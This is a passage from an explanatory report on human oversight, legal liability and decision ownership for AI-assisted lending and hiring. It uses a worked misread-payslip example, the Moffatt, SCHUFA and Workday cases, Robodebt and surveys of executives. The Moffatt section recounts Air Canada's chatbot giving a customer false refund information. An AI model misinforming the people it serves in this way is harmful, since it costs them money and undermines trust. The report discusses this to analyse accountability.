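Defenders of oversight reply that many reviewers never had a fair chance to do the job well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as depending first on how an organisation is designed, and then on what appears on the screen. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece, argues that having a person in the process is little evidence that the person has the authority, information and capacity to exercise judgment. In its example, an insurer's output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. If the team could check 100 a week, its share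 would fall from 10% to 2%. An underwriter whose daily files rose from 40 to 200 would have less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

Time, information and authority are necessary, but the experiments suggest they may not be enough. The very experienced radiologists could see the mammograms and were free to reject the AI's suggestions, yet they still misjudged more than half of the cases that the AI got wrong. The defence is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any failure on too little time or training. The lender could settle the question for its own underwriters by giving them what they say they need and then planting errors. If they still caught only 30%, Green's objection would apply, and the lender would have to justify using the agent without relying on the underwriters to correct it.

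### Choosing what people should check

Since reviewers' time is limited, the lender also has to choose where to use it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a case to send to people. They divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had language models rate each one. Under their rule, people should judge an aspect if the AI's ratings predict theirs poorly and the remaining differences affect the final score. An AI that is always too generous by the same amount needs little checking, because a simple adjustment can correct for it.

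Predictions of the average review score for 3,408 papers were almost as accurate with human ratings of only three aspects as with human ratings of all ten. But no reviewer worked this way. A language model extracted the human ratings from old reviews, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge probably made the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. Still, an underwriter might do more good by properly checking the income figure in each file than by skimming everything in it.

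Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, address a question closer to an auditor's, which is how to divide a fixed number of human checks among groups of cases. The best number for each group is proportional to:

√(w × A / k)

Here w is the group's importance, k is the cost of one check, and A is the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's answers. Suppose A is 0.16 for applicants paid fortnightly and 0.01 for those paid monthly, and the groups are equally important and equally costly to check. The square roots are 0.4 and 0.1, so 400 of 500 checks should go to the fortnightly group. Nobody knows A in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it as the checks come in. Compared with an equal split, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey.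 It is designed to estimate averages accurately, which suits an auditor better than a lender trying to stop individual mistakes.

A lender can instead have people review the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. COSO describes an agent that posts accounting entries automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and sends the rest to people. But COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong. If the document model reports high confidence for every fortnightly payslip it misreads, none of them will reach an underwriter this way.

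The lender should therefore also send underwriters a random sample of the confident cases. Suppose the model misreads 40 payslips among 1,000 applications a month, and the lender picks 5% of files at random. The first month's sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40. But if underwriters recognise only 30% of such errors, the chance that anyone notices the problem that month falls to about 45%.

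## Who does the law hold answerable for the decision?

If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant might blame the lender, the vendor that supplied the credit score, or a manager. Which of them is legally answerable depends on the country and the kind of complaint. It also depends on the date, because legislators and regulators postponed or replaced several of the relevant rules in 2025 and 2026.

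### A company and its chatbot

A company generally can't escape responsibility by blaming its own software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

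In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than a decision about a customer. But a lender that blamed its AI agent for a refusal would probably lose too. An auditor would still have to find out who at Air Canada was in charge of the chatbot, which the tribunal didn't need to know to settle the case.

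### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between an AI system's provider and its deployer. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants.

Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them a few days before they were due to start. For credit assessment and employment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

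Once the rules apply, the main duties for the vendor's score will be:

| | Vendor, as provider | Lender, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage the risks, test and document the system, and check that it meets the Act's requirements | Assess how its use could affect people's fundamental rights |
| Information | Write instructions that explain the system's limits | Follow the instructions and tell applicants about the system |
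| Data | Train and test the system on data of suitable quality | Make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to do so |

Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, so a lender whose underwriters catch only 30% of planted errors might still comply.

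If the lender turns a general-purpose AI system into an agent that assesses creditworthiness, it also takes on a provider's duties for that agent. The original supplier must then share documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing. But under the amended Article 25, the supplier owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An auditor should therefore read the supplier's terms, because the lender could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

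The misread payslip doesn't fit these duties very well. The lender must make sure its input data is relevant and representative, and an income figure is relevant even when it is wrong. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so a complaint under it would be stronger.

### When a score counts as the decision

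Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks chose whom to lend to. The court reasoned that under that reading only the bank would have a duty to explain the score, and it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

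The court did not say what percentage would count as "draws strongly". In the German case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. An auditor could look for the same pattern at the lender, but should allow for other reasons to refuse. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores below 600 and the lender refuses 950 of them. If 700 of them were also above the debt ceiling, the lender would have refused those anyway. It refused 250 of the other 300, or 83%. The lender still relies heavily on the score, but less than the 95% refusal rate suggests.

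The applicant with the misread payslip could not use SCHUFA to hold the vendor responsible, because the lender refused that loan over the debt ratio. The vendor and the lender can be answerable for different refusals, so an auditor has to establish the reason for each refusal.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case, writing after the AI Act amendments took effect, described those proposals as still under negotiation.

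### The right to reasons

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

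An explanation of this kind would probably have exposed the misread payslip. The applicant's debt payments are $900 a month and the ceiling is 40% of income, so the lender could have written, "We would have approved you with an income of at least $2,250 a month." The applicant, who earns $4,333 a month, would have noticed the mistake at once.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. "Debt too high relative to income" would probably be specific enough, but the applicant might not guess from it that the lender had recorded less than half their income. When a lender relies on a credit report, federal law also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision. In the EU, telling the applicant that the agency did not make the decision could now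 be incorrect.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. White & Case notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III, and the right is in Chapter IX. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that the right cannot apply before then.

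### Mobley v. Workday

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the leading American case on vendor liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The plaintiff, Mobley, said that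 one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that Workday's software had rejected him automatically.

Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agency theory the vendor apparently wouldn't be either. But she dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, because Mobley had alleged no facts to support it.

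The order decided only that Mobley's allegations would be enough if true. Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim in May 2025, and in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss the case, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The age claim may still fail on the law. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that the age statute doesn't protect job applicants against neutral practices that happen to hurt older people.

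More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

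Mobley's argument would not automatically work against the lender's score vendor, because credit applicants rely on different statutes. But Lin and the European judges both looked at what the supplier's output did in practice, and gave little weight to the supplier's claim that it only provided software or information.

### American regulators and states

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models (SR 11-7) in April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so at a large bank with the same process as the lender, it would cover a statistical credit score but not the agent that drafts the refusals. The OCC, the national bank regulator, announced the change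 in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinds 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and promises a request for information on banks' use of AI. For now, bankers have to resolve many questions about agents on their own, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

For the models it does cover, the guidance recommends making individuals responsible for key activities such as development, validation and monitoring. Like the tool owners that COSO recommends, these individuals may not be in charge of the refusals. The guidance also advises banks to validate vendors' products, even when a vendor keeps its code secret.

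Insurance regulators pay more attention to decisions. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and more than 20 states have since issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, decisions that insurers make or support with AI must comply with the same laws as their other decisions. Insurers should have a written AI programme, run by senior managers who answer to the board, and should seek the right to audit their suppliers. The bulletin mostly interprets existing insurance law, so an auditor must find the criteria for a good claims decision in each state's statutes and in the policy itself.

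State laws on automated decisions are still changing. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

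Colorado repealed its broad AI law before it took effect. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that the law voids contract terms that indemnify a party for its own violations. Neither the lender nor the vendor could therefore make the other pay for its own violations.

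### When a person's involvement counts

Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a lender can't avoid Article 22, which covers only "solely" automated decisions, just by having an underwriter sign each draft. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it closed over suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic.

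The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so through regulations.

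British lenders are freer than EU lenders to automate significant decisions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell applicants about such decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

California's privacy regulator has written the most testable definition. Under rules that businesses already using automated decision tools must follow from 1 January 2027, a reviewer's involvement counts only if the reviewer:

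- knows how to interpret the system's output;
- reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to change the decision.

An underwriter who never opens the payslip would probably fail the second condition. But the rules matter more to employers than to lenders, because California's privacy law exempts most loan data that federal financial-privacy law covers.

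Colorado's new law covers tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, so an underwriter's signature alone probably wouldn't exempt the lender. An auditor could measure the influence by having other underwriters decide a sample of files without seeing the agent's draft. Under the British and Californian tests, the auditor needs evidence of what the reviewer did. A careful reviewer who nearly always agrees with the agent could still be meaningfully involved, even if the draft strongly influences the decision.

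### Named managers in the UK

Most of these rules make organisations answerable. The UK's Senior Managers regime also attaches duties to named people in financial firms. It started with banks in 2016 and has covered most other authorised firms, including consumer lenders, since December 2019. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against the manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

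Using a supplier does not remove this duty. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers could not get into them. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK financial regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier responsible for the move.

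The regime has no separate senior role for AI. If the lender were British, one senior manager might be responsible for lending and another for technology and suppliers. If the vendor's score went wrong, each could argue that the other was responsible. The government began consulting on a lighter version of the regime in July 2025. Even under the full version, an auditor could not conclude from a manager's compliance that the decisions were good, because a manager who took reasonable steps has met the duty even if many refusals were wrong.

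### What the law leaves to the auditor

| Rule or case | Who answers | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | The company | Who inside the company controlled the chatbot |
| EU AI Act | The provider and the deployer | Whether the lender has become a provider, and whether its reviewers catch errors |
| GDPR and SCHUFA | The lender, and the score vendor if lenders draw strongly on its scores | How much the score affected refusals, and whether the underwriter's review was real |
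| Mobley | Employers and possibly their vendor | What the employers delegated, and whom the software scored |
| US bank guidance | The bank, with individuals responsible for work on models | Who is in charge of a decision that depends on several models |
| Insurance bulletin | The insurer, through its senior managers | Whether claims decisions followed the law and the policy |
| Senior Managers regime | The firm and a named manager | Whether that manager could change the decision, and what steps they took |

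The lender would have to answer for the misread payslip under almost any of these rules, because it extracted the income figure and applied the ceiling itself. A mistaken credit score would be harder to deal with, because the lender might have to explain a refusal without knowing which version of the vendor's model produced the score. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that in the EU, the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. The lender's auditor should therefore check whether the contract entitles the lender to that evidence, and ask the vendor for it in a few real cases to see whether it arrives.

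## How can an auditor establish who owned a decision?

The lender has to answer to the applicant it wrongly refused, but an auditor also needs to know who at the lender could have prevented the refusal and should now explain it. Staff may correctly reply that the underwriter signed the refusal, the agent drafted it, the document model misread the income and the head of consumer credit set the debt ceiling. These facts don't establish which person owned the decision.

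### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) explained that it is hard to hold any one official responsible for a government decision because many officials contribute to it in different ways. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson thought it better to examine each person's part than to follow the usual response of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He proposed asking whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

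In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects several common excuses. An underwriter who signed the refusal is still responsible even if a colleague would have signed it anyway, because the same excuse would clear every underwriter and leave nobody responsible. A manager who didn't know about the misread payslip is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. People who claim they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. An underwriter with three minutes for each file could not check everything, but could perhaps have warned someone.

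Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps no single person at the lender is responsible for "unfair lending", but someone may well be responsible for the lack of any check on pay periods.

### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn make the problem worse. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, it seems unfair to hold its maker or user responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The lender's document model seems to fit this argument, because nobody programmed it to treat fortnightly pay as monthly, and its developers may not know why it does.

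Thompson's later work contains probably the best reply, although it deals with oil spills and terrorist attacks rather than learning machines. It focuses on the design of the process instead of the harmful event. Someone at the lender decided to put a figure from an imperfect model straight into the debt ratio. That person did not have to predict this misreading, because anyone who buys such a model knows it will misread some documents. People who have the knowledge and power to fix a flawed process, and don't, are responsible for the harm that results.

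The people who designed a decision process may have left, or may have known too little at the time. Thompson therefore suggests appointing people in advance to oversee the process and change it when necessary. If these overseers neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to hold responsible.

This reply doesn't fully close the gap, because if the model failed in a way that no competent lender could have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But a decision owner has to explain the refusals and improve the process even when nobody was at fault. The lender can appoint an owner however unpredictable its software is, so it can't blame the software if it hasn't appointed one.

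### The nearest human

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

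The underwriter is in this position at the lender. An auditor who checks only who signed will make matters worse by naming in the report the person with the least power over the process.

### Charts, registers and named owners

Organisations usually record ownership in a register, which lists an owner for each system, or in a responsibility chart. The most common chart, RACI, lists who is responsible for doing the work on each item, who is accountable for it, and who should be consulted and informed.

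COSO recommends both: a named owner with the authority to change each generative AI tool, and a RACI chart for the parts that people can alter, such as prompts, the data that a system looks things up in, and the rules for transforming data. The lender's chart might look like this, leaving out the last two roles:

| Item | Does the work | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Document model | Data team | Operations manager |
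| Credit score | Vendor | Head of analytics |
| Agent's prompt and settings | Engineers | Automation manager |
| 40% debt ceiling | Credit analysts | Head of consumer credit |
| Review of drafts | Underwriters | Underwriting manager |

The lender has followed COSO's advice, but the chart has no row for refusals. The operations manager can replace the document model but can't make underwriters open the payslip, because that would slow down another manager's team. The automation manager can rewrite the agent's prompt but can't change the ceiling. All five managers could meet their own targets while the lender kept refusing people who qualify.

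Some good controls make ownership harder to establish. For COSO's agent that posts accounting entries, several people must approve any change to the confidence threshold. COSO also advises separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its outputs. These rules make it harder for one careless or dishonest person to do damage, but they also prevent anyone from changing the threshold alone. An auditor should find out who can propose a change, who can block it, and who is accountable if nobody proposes one.

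Deloitte points out another weakness of RACI charts, which is that they list roles as if authority were fixed. Suppose the lender's underwriters can override a draft for loans of up to $10,000 but need a manager's approval above that. The right name on the chart then depends on the size of the loan. If the lender draws up the chart in January and by March lets the agent send some refusals by itself, the chart will be wrong for those refusals.

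Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, and found that 23% worked at companies that put AI agents on their organisation charts. The researchers then asked managers to check documents that contained errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, and others that an "AI employee" or a human employee had.

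The label made no detectable difference on average. But at companies with AI agents on their org charts, managers who believed they were checking an AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors than those who believed it came from an AI tool. They also asked for further review 44% more often, and assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to themselves. This subgroup had at most about 290 managers, divided among three labels, so the result needs repeating. According to a summary by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, treating agents as employees did not increase the use of AI.

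An AI agent can't lose its job or its bonus, so if the lender's chart listed the agent as accountable for its drafts, an auditor should treat that row as blank.

### Tracing a decision backwards

Internal auditors should be able to trace AI-influenced decisions to named roles with authority and responsibility, according to ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), an article from a British accountancy body. It doesn't set out how to do this. The procedure below is a working one that builds on Thompson's tests:

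1. Draw a sample of real decisions, including approvals and overrides as well as refusals.
2. Start each trace at the letter the applicant received, and work back to the first document or data source.
3. At every step, ask who could have changed the result, who knew enough to do so, who set the objective or threshold, and who would have had to answer for a mistake.
4. Compare the answers with the official chart.

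The sample can be much smaller than one for estimating error rates, because ownership depends mostly on how the lender organises its work and varies less from file to file than errors do. If a tenth of refusals had no owner, 30 random traces would have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor should add some unusual files, such as large loans and decisions made just after a vendor's update. Ideally, a second auditor would also trace a few of the same files independently. If the two auditors name different owners, their questions are too vague.

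Suppose the auditor traces the refusal caused by the misread payslip and finds this:

| Step, latest first | Who could have changed the result? | Who knew enough? | Who set the objective or threshold? | Who would have had to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter signs | The underwriter, by opening the payslip | The underwriter had the payslip, but only three minutes for the file | The underwriting manager, through a daily target | The underwriter, but only for the number of files completed |
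| Agent drafts "decline" | The automation manager, by having the agent compare the income with the bank statements | The automation manager knew that extracted figures are sometimes wrong | The head of consumer credit, through the 40% ceiling | The automation manager, but only for drafts that break the policy |
| Vendor supplies score | Nobody, because the lender refused the loan over the debt ratio | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
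| Document model reads payslip | The operations manager, by making the model record the pay period | The operations manager had received two complaints about fortnightly pay | The operations manager, who accepted 99% accuracy | The operations manager, but only for average accuracy |

Three people could have changed the result, and the managers could also have changed it for every similar applicant. The last column is more worrying because it shows that nobody would have had to answer for refusing an applicant who qualified.

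The auditor shouldn't fill in such a table from interviews alone, because people tend to understate their authority after something goes wrong. The auditor can test whether a manager could change a setting by looking for the last time they did so, or by checking whether their login permits it. To test whether the manager had to answer for refusals, the auditor can ask for the minutes of a meeting where someone with power over the manager questioned them about refusals.

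Knowing the outcome can distort staff's answers, so the auditor should trace correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Before telling staff how each file turned out, the auditor should ask them what they knew at the time.

### Three possible findings

The same refusal could lead to different findings, depending on what else the auditor discovers.

Minutes might show that the head of consumer credit approved the use of extracted incomes in refusals, can order changes at every step, and explains wrongful refusals to the board each quarter. That person would then be the sole owner of this refusal, even though the chart lists them only for the debt ceiling and someone else signed the letter.

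A decision can have several owners with divided duties. The lender might have agreed in writing that the operations manager answers for the facts in each file, that the head of consumer credit answers for the policy, and that either can halt refusals until the other fixes a problem. This can work if every kind of mistake has an owner. To test this, the auditor can interview the two managers separately, describe the same invented mistake to each, and ask who would have to fix it. If each names the other, the written agreement has a gap.

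The operations manager might say that accuracy was on target, the automation manager that the agent followed the policy, and the head of consumer credit that the ceiling was sensible. If none of them could order a check on pay periods, and the board never asked about wrongful refusals, nobody owned the decision.

The auditor should name someone as the owner only if that person had both the authority and a real duty to look at these refusals. Naming the chief executive to avoid this last finding would be useless, because the chief executive can in theory change anything and so would own every decision at the lender. The auditor can fairly recommend an owner for future decisions, as long as the report doesn't imply that this person owned past ones.

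Auditors may also prefer not to name anyone. Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson finds this choice politically understandable, but thinks an inquiry that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision-makers.

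The lender's auditor faces a milder version of this problem, because staff may be less open if they expect punishment. The auditor could report which role owned the decision and leave fault to a separate process.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how widely ownership of a decision can spread even without AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the government took yearly totals from the tax office and divided them by 26. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and nothing while on benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. People received a bill if they couldn't disprove the figure, which often required payslips from years before. The government unlawfully claimed about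 A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the scheme back through two departments and several ministers to the Cabinet. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services had advised that this kind of income averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. Tribunal members later rejected averaged debts in individual cases, but Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging.

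The four questions from the tracing procedure would have helped here. Ministers and senior officials could have changed the results. The lawyers knew enough but had no power to stop the scheme. The government had set the objective of saving money and had already counted the savings in its budget. While the scheme was running, hardly anyone had to answer for a wrong debt, because recipients had to prove it was wrong.

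Matthias's argument can't explain this failure, since anyone could have predicted the averaging rule's results with simple arithmetic. The Royal Commission criticised individuals by name and referred some for further investigation, and in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Investigators did identify the people responsible, but it took them years.

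### Surveys on ownership and blame

Some of the widely quoted figures suggesting that most organisations don't know who owns their AI-influenced decisions are very weak. ICAEW writes that over 60% of organisations using AI report that they have not clearly documented accountability for AI-driven decisions, but gives no source. The full headline of DBusiness' *86% of All Enterprises Lack a Clear AI Strategy* includes the words "who is in charge", but the number comes from a survey of more than 500 executives by the consultancy Altimetrik and HFS Research, in which 14% had a documented AI strategy with clear goals. The other 86% lack such a strategy but may still know who is in charge.

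A better-documented survey gives a much lower figure. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that between 15% and 19% of chief information security officers (CISOs) said no single executive was accountable for AI governance, with similar results across company sizes. The survey, by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, put its AI questions to 514 CISOs. They most often named themselves as accountable at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue (26%), and the chief information officer at companies with $1 billion to $10 billion (38%).

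Of the 73 people who answered for the largest companies, 22% named a head of AI and 18% named the chief information officer, a difference of only about three people.

Answers about blame depend heavily on who is answering. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 professionals who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). Another 20% didn't know.

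By contrast, 52% of the 2,501 technology chiefs surveyed in 8x8's *CIOs Carry the Blame for AI Failure* (2026) hold the chief information officer accountable when an AI agent makes an error. Many of them are chief information officers themselves. 8x8, the communications company that commissioned the survey, also claims that these officers often lack the authority to prevent failures, but its announcement gives no figure for that.

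In a survey of workers by the software company Asana, reported by Startups Magazine, 20% blamed the end user when an AI agent failed, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. Another 39% thought nobody was responsible or didn't know. Workers blamed the end user most often, as Elish's idea would predict, but only slightly more often than the IT team.

IBM (2026) comes closest to measuring the mismatch between authority and accountability. In its survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their organisations held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells tools and advice for controlling AI, and executives have reason to play down their own control. Still, TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports a similar complaint from security chiefs, who could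 be blamed for incidents they can't prevent.

All of these surveys collected opinions about AI in general. None of the researchers examined an actual decision to check who could have changed it, so the share of AI-influenced decisions without an owner is still unknown.

### One named owner or shared responsibility?

In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a single, named human owner who takes responsibility if it does something wrong. This would have helped the managers who shifted responsibility to the AI. But an agent's owner is still a tool owner, and may have no authority over the refusals.

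*The rise of AI accountability* (2026), a report from the British standards body BSI, compares four ways to assign accountability for AI: a chief AI officer, an existing executive with a wider remit, a council or committee, and ownership by each business unit. It finds little evidence that any one consistently works better or prevents more failures than the others. BSI still argues that a named person provides clarity and direction. That is plausible, but BSI does not test the claim, and it sells training and certification in AI management.

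There are good reasons to share responsibility. Perhaps no one at the lender understands the document model, the vendor's score and consumer credit law equally well. A single owner may also be slow to report problems that reflect badly on them. Thompson wants the people who oversee a process to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict, because the people who know a process best usually work closely with those who run it.

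When people share ownership of a decision, nobody may take responsibility for a problem that falls between two people's areas, as happened with the misread payslip. Experiments on teams of AI agents have found a similar diffusion of responsibility. A committee makes this worse if every member can say they raised the issue and were outvoted.

The lender should probably have one owner for each type of decision, such as personal-loan refusals, and separate people in charge of each tool. The decision owner must be able to get answers from the people who understand the models, and to overrule them, but doesn't need to understand every model. An independent reviewer, such as internal audit, can then check on the owner. This is a judgment about how organisations work, and nobody seems to have tested it in a trial.

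A single owner without enough authority would still be a crumple zone, though a more senior one, taking the blame for decisions they couldn't control. The head of consumer credit can't rewrite the vendor's model, but should at least be able to stop using its score, or to halt refusals while someone investigates. Many organisations may not have given anyone that power in a form they can use. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. An auditor can test this at the lender by asking the owner to pause automated drafting for an hour on a quiet afternoon, and noting whose permission the owner needs.

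## What records make it possible to reconstruct a decision?

If the lender's decision owner halts refusals because of a misread payslip, someone has to find out what went wrong and which other applicants it affected. They will need the decision record, the evidence the lender kept about each decision. A log that shows only "declined, 9 March" would hardly help.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes recording six kinds of information: the context of the decision, its logic, the thresholds, signs of quality such as confidence scores, any human override, and the timing. Solozobov developed the proposal from work on fraud detection and has not yet tested it in real organisations.

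### A record of the refused loan

The record below covers similar ground, but divides it into items that an auditor could ask the lender for by name.

| Item | Entry for the refused applicant | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copy of the payslip; extracted income of $2,000 a month; debt payments of $900 a month | Whether the extracted income matches the payslip |
| Retrieved documents | Credit policy, version 12 | Whether the agent looked up the policy in force that day |
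| Prompt | Drafting instructions, version 8 | Whether the instructions told the agent to compare the income with the bank statements |
| Model and configuration | Document model 4.2; credit score model 7.1; the agent's language model and settings | Whether an update caused the mistake |
| Threshold | Debt ratio of 45%, against a ceiling of 40% | Whether the refusal follows from the figures |
| Recommendation | "Decline: debt too high relative to income", 10:42 | Whether the final decision differs from the draft |
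| Reviewer's action and reasons | Underwriter signed at 10:45 without opening the payslip; no reason given | Whether the underwriter checked anything |
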